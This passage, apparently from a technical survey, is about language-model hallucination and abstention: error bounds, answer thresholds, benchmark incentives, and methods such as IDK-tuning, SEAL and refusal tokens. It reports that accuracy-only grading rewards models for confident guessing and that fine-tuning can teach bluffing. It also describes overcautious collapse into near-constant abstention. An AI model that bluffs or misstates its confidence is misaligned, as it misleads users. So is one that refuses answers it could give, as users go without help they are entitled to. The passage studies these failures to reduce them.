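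Anyone reading uncertainty from a long answer therefore has to break it into claims first. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people, and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. To score a claim, they computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. The scores picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. But with about seven claims per biography and three new answers to every question about each claim, checking one short biography could take dozens of extra generations.

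## Deciding when a model should answer and when it should abstain

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model must write falsehoods about some kinds of fact. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as a person's birthday or who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic, by contrast, follows rules, so a model can learn to add numbers it has never seen added.

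### Facts that appear only once

The error rate on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them are missing from the training text, which we can estimate from the text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement has about a 20% chance of being new to the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

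If 20% of the birthday facts in a base model's training data appear exactly once, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. About 20% of the birthdays people state would then be missing from the training data, and a base model that matches the statistics of its corpus gives such birthdays equally often. It has no information about them, so each guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. Country capitals appear many times, so for them the bound is zero.

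Kalai and Vempala made the conditions easy for the model, with a corpus that contains no false statements and a world that doesn't change. Their model also writes freely, without answering questions. The 2025 paper adds questions, and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. With N training examples, its bound holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. The third term can make a large difference. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples, but about 19% for a billion.

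Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is no higher than about s. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On all other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as human writers do and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner shows why adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus wouldn't solve the problem. If writers answer a certain kind of question 70% of the time, a calibrated model answers it 70% of the time, even when it never saw the answer.

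*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, cites experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), calibration and errors. But singletons can't account for every falsehood. Most books and articles are mentioned in many places because authors publicize their work, but language models still became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

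### Generating a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one

The 2025 paper covers these other errors by comparing text generation with a simpler task. A classifier sees one text at a time and has to label it valid or false. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. Let |E| be the number of plausible falsehoods and |V| the number of valid texts. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The paper's Corollary 1 then states:

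err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that the model generates a false text. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of texts the classifier labels wrongly. The miscalibration δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts with a probability above the cut-off and how often people write them.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. In the first, a falsehood lies above the cut-off. The test presents any given falsehood with probability 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds that much to the classification error. The model generates this falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

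In the second kind, valid texts lie below the cut-off. Suppose these make up 30% of what people write. Valid texts are half of the test, so the classifier mislabels 15% of the test items this way. If δ is small, the model also writes texts from below the cut-off about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% is false, which is again about twice the classification error.

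The example of a single unseen birthday shows how tight the bound can be. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore labels every date false, including the true one, for a classification error of exactly one half. By the corollary, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and it is in fact 364/365, or 99.726%.

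Pretraining should keep δ small for the same reason that it should calibrate whole answers. If δ isn't zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the cut-off by a common factor would reduce the loss. Having a small δ is a condition at only one cut-off, so it is weaker than the calibration researchers have measured in base models.

Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers fail, and the corollary implies that their explanations also apply to text generation. One is that the model represents the problem badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It processes tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. Another explanation is computational difficulty. A model that can't break a cipher can't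 tell the right decryption of a message from a wrong one, so if it is calibrated, it must produce wrong ones.

### Why falsehoods are not inevitable

The bounds don't show that language models will never stop making things up. Some writers have drawn that conclusion, but Kalai and Vempala warned against reading their result that way. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If people give that reply 5% of the time and the model gives it 100% of the time, δ is 0.95. As a classifier, the model rejects every valid text except "I don't know", so its classification error is 0.475. Twice 0.475 minus 0.95 is zero, so the corollary allows an error rate of zero.

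A more useful system could also avoid errors by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, doing sums with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The bounds apply to models that fit the distribution of human text, as pretrained models do, but post-training can move a model away from that distribution.

An assistant that avoids these errors must therefore be miscalibrated in the sense of δ, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it. It can still accurately estimate its chance of being right. For example, a model can estimate that its best guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right, and abstain for that reason. It needs a rule that turns the estimate into a decision to answer or abstain.

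### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. The rule is called Chow's rule after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern-recognition systems in 1970.

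| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer threshold | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Average score for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An equivalent scheme gives partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. More generally, if a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b points and abstaining earns g points, the threshold is (b + g)/(a + b). Multiplying a, b and g by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold.

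The rule works only if p is accurate. With L at 3, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right has an estimated average gain of 0.6 points from answering. If its real chance is 60%, it loses 0.6 points on average. An overconfident model like this would do better with a higher cut-off.

The rule also doesn't specify how large L, the penalty for a wrong answer, should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty above zero.

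### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so L and the threshold are both 0. Even guessing a random date then scores higher on average than abstaining, by 1/365 of a point. This is still true for a model with a search engine whenever the search finds nothing.

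Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 hard factual questions from the previous section. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions, wrong on 76.8%, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses even a tenth of a point. GPT-5-mini was still unreliable, since 57% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini.

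Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 points, while "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user.

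Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models always optimized for taking exams, and that adding a few specialized tests of made-up facts won't help while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Their claim is about developers' incentives, and *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause the problem. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy.

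### Stating the threshold in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams have done it, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. AI developers sometimes do it too, as in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the usual practice.

One approach is to tell the model how its answers will be scored. Each question would end with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, for example, 75% confident, and would explain that a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2.) If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may differ only in their guesses about the scoring, and which of them scores better depends on the penalty.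 If the prompt does state it, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues had already put explicit penalties into prompts in 2025.

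The other change is to add these instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Otherwise, a model that improves on a separate honesty test still falls on the main leaderboards.

The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric" and tests whether they would make a method for reducing errors more attractive to developers. In this method, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question didn't mention scoring, the method lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

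When the instructions stated the scoring, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero is weaker evidence for the method because the researchers used a different procedure there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Stating the scoring also helped without the consistency check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while the other two models gained less.

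The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the threshold doesn't correct their overconfidence.

There are objections to the proposal, some of which appear in the original paper. People rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, so a model could learn to follow stated thresholds and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores hedged or partial answers and requests for clarification. A model may have to judge the stakes from context, and a test that always states them can't measure that ability.

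### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

A prompt that states payoffs can also be used outside benchmarks to make an existing model more selective without training it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual questions. Its prompt contains an instruction to report confidence with each answer, payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and five principles, including to tell the truth and not to make assumptions without evidence. By the formula above, these payoffs imply an answer threshold of 0.7.

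To test whether the model abstains on the right questions, the researchers ask it for a best guess after each abstention and count how many of these withheld answers are wrong. Their main measure is the share of wrong answers that the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. A model that abstains at random scores 0, and one that withholds all its wrong answers and no right ones scores 1.

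The main test used PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. Each table cell gives coverage, then the error rate among answers.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97%, 53.3% | 99.9%, 44.4% | 96.3%, 68.3% |
| Prompt to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0%, 22.0% | 70.4%, 32.5% | 0.2%, 12.1% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4%, 32.3% | 70.6%, 33.0% | 44.7%, 57.1% |
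| I-CALM | 56.4%, 35.5% | 70.6%, 32.2% | 44.7%, 51.5% |

For the third method, the researchers ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM did, so the last two rows are directly comparable. I-CALM did slightly better with Gemini, clearly better with Llama and worse with GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% on their main measure, but most of it comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest model, which gained 78%. Gemini gained 16% and GPT-5 mini lost 8%. The simple prompt to admit uncertainty had unpredictable effects and made Llama abstain on almost everything.

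With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. Removing the payoffs raised these figures to 76% and 43%, and removing the principles instead raised them to 68% and 42%. Without the confidence report, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers that would have been right. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt scored better on the main measure than versions without the principles or the reward for abstaining.

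However, the models weren't applying the answer threshold. More than 30% of each model's answers were wrong, whereas the rate would be below 30% if every answer had more than a 70% chance of being right. Under the announced scoring rule, GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, all less than the 0.40 they would have scored by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini would have scored about 0.45 with the simple prompt to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

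The mismatch is clearer with extreme payoffs. In runs with GPT-5 mini that left out the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. This raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.7 to 0.994, but the error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. They then returned the penalty to 1 and offered 40 points for abstaining, which makes answering a mistake at any level of confidence. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given. It evidently becomes more careful when "I don't know" earns a large reward, but does not calculate when an answer is worth the risk.

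## Training an "I don't know" token on unlabelled text

Prompts can make a model abstain more often, but they don't train it. In ordinary training text, the label is always the writer's next word. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) introduces IDK-tuning, which adds admissions of ignorance to the labels automatically. The method adds one new token, meaning "I don't know", to a pretrained model's vocabulary and continues pretraining on ordinary text with an altered loss. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the target probability goes to the new token.

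### How the altered loss works

IDK-tuning keeps the usual one-hot target when the model already ranks the true token first. When the model ranks another token first, IDK-tuning moves a share λ of the target from the true token to the IDK token:

λ = Π × (1 − p(true)/p(top))

Here p(true) is the model's probability for the actual next token, and p(top) is its probability for the token it ranks as most likely. Cohen and colleagues set Π, the upper bound on the share, to 1/2.

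Suppose a text says "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and just before the last word the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.2. The ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's is 0.4, so λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3. The target becomes 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for the IDK token. If we treat λ as a fixed number, the gradient is still the predicted probability minus the target. The upward push on "Canberra" therefore shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, and the IDK token gets an upward push of almost 0.3. "Sydney" gets a downward push of 0.5, the same as it would with the ordinary target.

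When the model ranks the true token first, the loss includes a second term, −ln(1 − p(IDK)), which penalizes the model for putting probability on the IDK token. Cross-entropy already pushes the IDK token's score down in these cases. The second term has the same gradient on that score, so it doubles the push.

| Model's favourite token | Loss |
|---|---|
| The true token | −ln p(true) − ln(1 − p(IDK)) |
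| Any other token | −(1 − λ) ln p(true) − λ ln p(IDK) |

Because Π is 1/2, the true token always keeps at least half of the target. A model can still learn to output the IDK token, because the true token varies from text to text while the IDK token stays the same. Suppose the model gives one surname a probability of 0.2 and 80 other surnames 0.01 each, and these probabilities match how often each name occurs. The most likely surname is correct one time in five. The other four times, λ is 0.475, so the IDK token's average target is 0.38, compared with 0.2 for the most likely surname and about 0.005 for each of the others. The penalty for false alarms lowers the IDK token's share to about 0.32, which is still higher than any single name's.

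### What the weight measures

λ doesn't quite measure the model's uncertainty, as a few values show, although Cohen and colleagues call it the "uncertainty factor" and describe it as larger when the model is more uncertain.

| Probability of the true token | Probability of the favourite | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 (same token) | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

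The weight λ depends on how much more probability the model gave a wrong token than the right one, not on how evenly it spread probability across tokens. λ is small in the second row, where the model splits its probability among several tokens, and close to its maximum in the last row, where the model is nearly certain and wrong.

The last row is less of a problem than it looks if the model is calibrated. A token with a probability of 0.9 is then right nine times in ten, and λ is zero each time. If the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single alternative, the IDK token's average target is only about 0.04. Even splits are a bigger problem. If a model rightly gives two tokens 0.5 each, they tie for first place and λ is zero whichever occurs. λ is also zero when a model spreads its guess evenly over all 365 possible birthdays, even though it clearly doesn't know the answer. Exact ties are rare in practice,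 though, and the formula favours the IDK token most when there is a mild favourite and a long tail of alternatives, as with the surnames.

The altered loss is also no longer a proper scoring rule, because its target depends on the model's own forecast. In the surname example, the targets for the 80 rarer names fall by nearly half, while the favourite's target stays at 0.2. The favourite's share of the target among ordinary tokens therefore rises from 20% to 32%, although it is still right only 20% of the time. Anyone who wants to use an IDK-tuned model's other probabilities would have to recheck their calibration.

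### Results on factual questions

In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on about a billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They also tuned BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and six models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family built for research.

Base models continue text, so the researchers had GPT-4 turn questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Michael Jackson was born in". They report precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of all questions that it answers correctly. Dividing recall by precision gives coverage, the share of questions that it answers at all.

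On TriviaQA, IDK-tuning raised Mistral's precision from 52.0% to 72.5% and left recall at 52.0%. Wrong answers fell from 48% of all questions to about 20%. On PopQA, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1% and wrong answers fell from 64.5% of questions to under 6%, but recall also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%, a loss of more than two-fifths of the right answers. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the tuned model outscores the original on PopQA when a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point.

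The researchers compared IDK-tuning with several of the readouts described earlier. Each table cell gives coverage, then the error rate among answers.

| Method, all on Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100%, 48.0% | 100%, 64.5% |
| Cut-off on the first token's probability | 58%, 29.6% | 32%, 35.4% |
| P(True) | 81%, 41.2% | 72%, 59.7% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 77%, 31.5% | 30%, 31.3% |
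| IDK-tuning | 72%, 27.5% | 26%, 21.9% |

The fourth method came closest to IDK-tuning. The paper calls it semantic entropy, but it is actually a cut-off on semantic confidence, where the model answers if more than half of its sampled answers fall into one group. On F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, IDK-tuning beat it by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across five sets of facts. But F1 gives little credit for avoiding errors. On PopQA, the tuned model even has a lower F1 than the original model, which got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong. IDK-tuning and the fourth method kept almost the same number of right answers on PopQA, but IDK-tuning gave about 38% fewer wrong ones. IDK-tuning also needs only one pass through the model, while the fourth method needs repeated sampling for every question.

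The comparison isn't entirely fair. The agreement method had a fixed cut-off of one half, and a stricter one might have removed more errors. P(True) had no solved examples in its prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that it works poorly without them. But the extra training text doesn't explain the gains, because Mistral's accuracy barely changed when the researchers trained it on the same sample of The Pile with the ordinary loss (52.2% on TriviaQA and 35.2% on PopQA).

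The pattern held on a group of standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, but with a larger loss of right answers. Average precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, while recall fell from 28.2% to 20.8%. Larger models kept more of their right answers after tuning, but their precision was only slightly higher than that of small models.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the tuned Mistral's remaining errors. In 68.5% of them, the original model had given the same wrong answer. In 9%, the original model had been right. Another 16% weren't really errors, because the tuned model had written something like "unknown" or "mystery" instead of using the IDK token. Tuning may have taught the model to abstain in ordinary words too, but there is no count of such answers from the original model to compare with.

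It's less clear whether IDK-tuning gives the model more information about its own errors or only a way to report what it already had. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its next answer would be right. They conclude that IDK-tuning makes these predictions more accurate. But using the best layer of each model, the classifiers were more accurate for the tuned Mistral than for the untuned one on only seven of sixteen datasets, and less accurate on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83% on PopQA and fell from 76% to 69% on TriviaQA. These results fit at least as well with the explanation that IDK-tuning only gives the model a way to report information it already had.

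### How the training fails

Without its safeguards, IDK-tuning teaches the model to put most of its probability on the IDK token everywhere. Suppose Π is 1, and a model gives the IDK token a probability of 0.999 and the true token 0.0005 whatever the text. Then λ is almost 1, nearly all of the target is on the IDK token, and the loss is about 0.005, which is almost perfect but requires no knowledge of language. If Π is 1/2, half of the target stays on the true token, and the same probabilities give a loss of 3.8.

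The other safeguard is the penalty for false alarms, but it applies only while the true token ranks first. Once the IDK token ranks first after some prefix, every continuation counts as a wrong prediction, so the penalty no longer applies there. In tests on Mistral, raising Π led to more justified abstentions and a few more unjustified ones. The penalty reduced unjustified abstentions, as did letting λ vary with the model's probabilities instead of fixing it. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar collapse into constant abstention, for different reasons.

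The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, failed in another way. The IDK token was new to them, and its starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Because the loss contains the logarithm of that probability, the loss became enormous and the resulting updates badly damaged the models. Their predictions drifted towards giving every token the same probability, and at its worst the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Both recovered somewhat but never regained their original performance. In the next largest model, with 410 million parameters, the starting probability was below 5 in a billion, but that was enough to keep training stable. Cohen and colleagues suspect that starting the token at a higher probability would solve the problem.

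A third failure affects even the models that trained well. In long texts, the IDK token was so likely to turn up somewhere that the researchers ignored it and took the most probable ordinary token instead. Under this rule, Mistral's summaries were almost as good as before the tuning. On one test of summarizing legal text, its score for overlap with human summaries fell from 17.5 to 17.2. But the rule also prevents the model from using the token to express uncertainty in long texts.

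### Open choices and missing knowledge

The IDK token appears so often because many next words are open choices. After "For breakfast she had", a writer could continue with "toast", "eggs" or "nothing", and no amount of knowledge about breakfast would let a model predict which with certainty. After "The deputy mayor was born in", only one month is correct, but a model may not have learned it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and only epistemic uncertainty calls for "I don't know".

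IDK-tuning can't tell the two cases apart, because λ depends only on two probabilities, which can be identical in both. The test sentences have the same problem. The instructions to GPT-4 gave "Michael Jackson was born in" as an example of how to reword a question about where he was born, but "1958" is as correct a continuation as "Gary, Indiana".

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their loss may make no sense for many tokens, and suggest applying it only to tokens likely to convey facts, such as the names of people and places. Software can find most of these names, so the method would still need no human labels. This restriction would exclude some open choices, such as what someone ate for breakfast, but not all of them, since a novelist can give a character any name. It would also exclude facts stated in common words, such as whether a whale is a fish.

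Another approach uses the raw scores behind the probabilities. Softmax discards their overall level, so adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats that level as a sign of how much relevant experience the model has. On this view, if all the scores are low but one stands out, the model lacks knowledge but can still tell which token should come next, as when it repeats the name of a medicine from earlier in its answer. By the same logic, several high scores would suggest that there are several good options. But the pretraining loss doesn't depend on the overall level, so the loss itself doesn't give the level this meaning. Whether the level has this meaning in a particular model has to be tested.

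### The same loss on questions and answers

Training on questions and answers is a simpler way to avoid most open choices. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on 10,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia, reusing the formula for λ, the bound of 1/2 and the penalty for false alarms. They call their method SEAL and the new token a reject token.

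SEAL usually does not output the reject token. Instead, it explores eight candidate answers in parallel and penalizes those in which the reject token had a high probability during generation. This steers the model towards answers it has better grounds for, without making it abstain. With Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on PopQA was 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.0% with SEAL. The SEAL-trained model reached 36.3% when it took the most probable token at each step, so the search accounts for about two-fifths of the gain.

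Part of the improvement recovers accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Wikipedia supported 33.1% of the claims in biographies written by the original Llama base model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a separate set of 2,000 long answers lowered this to 25.0%, and SEAL raised it to 29.8%.

The reject token can also trigger abstention. If the model produces it partway through an answer, the software discards the text and has the model write a refusal. Huang and colleagues tested how well the token separates known from unknown facts on 500 PopQA questions, half of which the base model could answer. They cut each answer off just before the fact, as in "George Rankin is a". The token's probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known facts, and the token was among the model's top three predictions for 77.8% of the unknown ones. The signal is therefore useful just before a fact, but they had to choose that position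 by hand.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues against making the decision token by token. It proposes a fine-tuning method that judges whole questions by how often the model already answers them correctly. SEAL was about 4 points less accurate than this method on two datasets unlike the training data. But the comparison counted every SEAL answer containing the special token as wrong, so abstentions may account for some of the gap. On the paper's combined measure of accuracy and abstention, SEAL did as well or better on four of five datasets, though the researchers consider that measure hard to interpret for SEAL. SEAL also moved the model's probabilities further from the base model's than ordinary fine-tuning did.

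### "Don't know" as a request for more computation

SEAL and IDK-tuning both start from a pretrained model. Cohen and colleagues say they did so because training a competitive model from scratch costs too much and because λ relies on the model's probabilities already being roughly sensible. Early in pretraining, a model has learned little except which words are common. It would rank a word like "the" first almost everywhere, and nearly half of the target for most rarer words would go to the IDK token. Cohen and colleagues left training from scratch to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a run since.

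*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) trains a model from scratch with a "don't know" output, but for a different purpose. When the model produces this output, it gets another step of computation before it has to predict the next token. It can do this up to three times and must then predict the token.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model eventually outputs the true token. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.2 now and would have 0.5 after one more step. If the model outputs "don't know" with probability d, its overall probability of outputting the true token is 0.2(1 − d) + 0.5d. Answering at once gives a loss of 1.61 and waiting gives 0.69, so training raises d. If the extra step would leave the probability at 0.2, d doesn't affect the loss, and adding a small penalty for each delay makes training lower d. The model can't minimize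 the loss by always outputting "don't know", because the last step requires a prediction. Galashov and colleagues contrast this with IDK-tuning, which needs several makeshift rules to prevent collapse. They also set the starting probability of "don't know" to 0.9, which avoided the near-zero start that ruined the smallest Pythia models.

In training experiments with a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, perplexity on web text was 12.89 without pauses, 12.50 with three pauses after every token and the ordinary loss, and 12.05 with the new loss. The model paused little after words with predictable continuations, such as "according", and longer after plural nouns such as "students". Its "don't know" token predicted only loosely where another step would help, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.38.

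This loss handles open choices better than IDK-tuning does, since more computation won't reveal what someone had for breakfast. It also won't reveal the deputy mayor's birthday if the model never learned it, so the output, which means "not yet", can't be used to tell a user that an answer is missing. Galashov and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to computation the model has not yet done, rather than to gaps in its training data.

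### Tokens trained on labelled answers

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) give up the advantage of unlabelled text to get a token with a clearer meaning. In *Refusal Tokens*, they put one token in front of every refusal in the fine-tuning data and another in front of every normal reply. The trained model then begins by predicting which kind of reply to give. The user sets a cut-off, and the model refuses if the probability of the refusal token exceeds it.

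In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it if the cut-off is low, but that Orwell wrote it in 1952 if the cut-off is high. The user can change the cut-off without retraining the model, whereas IDK-tuning sets the balance between errors and abstentions during training, through Π.

If the refusal token's probability accurately estimated the chance of a wrong answer, Chow's rule would give the cut-off. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model should refuse whenever that probability exceeds 0.25. Jain and colleagues warn that the probability may not be calibrated, and they try many cut-offs instead. Another problem is that the token is trained to predict whether the training data contained a refusal, not whether this model would have answered wrongly. Their roughly 10,000 refusals cover unsafe requests as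 well as questions that are incomplete or have no known answer. A separate token for each category lets a developer make the model refuse more often in one category without affecting the others.

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) has the model answer the training questions, adds a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The fine-tuned model's probabilities for these tokens give a confidence score, which can be used to decide whether to pass a question to another model.

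The position of the token also matters. A refusal token comes before the answer, so the model has to judge whether it can answer before it has written anything, while a confidence token comes last and lets the model judge the answer it has written. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared the options and found that an "I don't know" token worked better after the full answer than before it or in place of it. With the token at the end, its probability stayed near zero until the answer was almost complete. But by then the model has already written its doubtful answer, so the software has to either hold the text back until the token arrives or show users the answer with a warning not to trust it.

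## Fine-tuning on examples that admit uncertainty

A model can also learn to express doubt in ordinary words, without a special token, through fine-tuning on a dataset built for that model. A developer asks the model thousands of questions and decides whether it knows the answer to each one. The training target is the answer if the model knows it, and otherwise "I don't know" or an answer followed by an expression of doubt. The model then trains on these targets with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, usually computed only on the reply.

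Suppose the model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, which lost that status in 1997. The fine-tuning target is "Canberra" for the first question and "I don't know" for the second. The developer hopes that the model will also learn to say "I don't know" to other questions it would get wrong. The model's internal activity already contains some information about whether an answer is likely to be right, and training can link that information to the words "I don't know".

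The targets also determine, roughly, how sure the model has to be before it answers. Suppose it is right on 30% of questions of a certain kind and can't tell which ones. Then 70% of the targets are "I don't know", and training with cross-entropy moves the probability of that reply towards 0.7. If the model always gives its most probable reply, it will abstain on all of these questions, but it will answer every question of a kind it gets right 80% of the time. It switches from abstaining to answering when its accuracy is near one half, which is the answer threshold when a wrong answer loses one point. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.75 can sample several answers to each training question and make the target "I don't know" unless more than three-quarters of them are right.

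### Why the examples have to fit the model

People or other models write most fine-tuning data, and what they know differs from what the model being trained knows. If the writer knows a fact that the model lacks, the example teaches the model to state something it has no grounds for, and many such examples may teach it to bluff. If the writer says "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the example teaches it to express needless doubt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trace the concern about bluffing to several earlier writers, including Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in 2023.

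Katie Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those replies stated facts confidently, the model confidently states something that looks like a fact.

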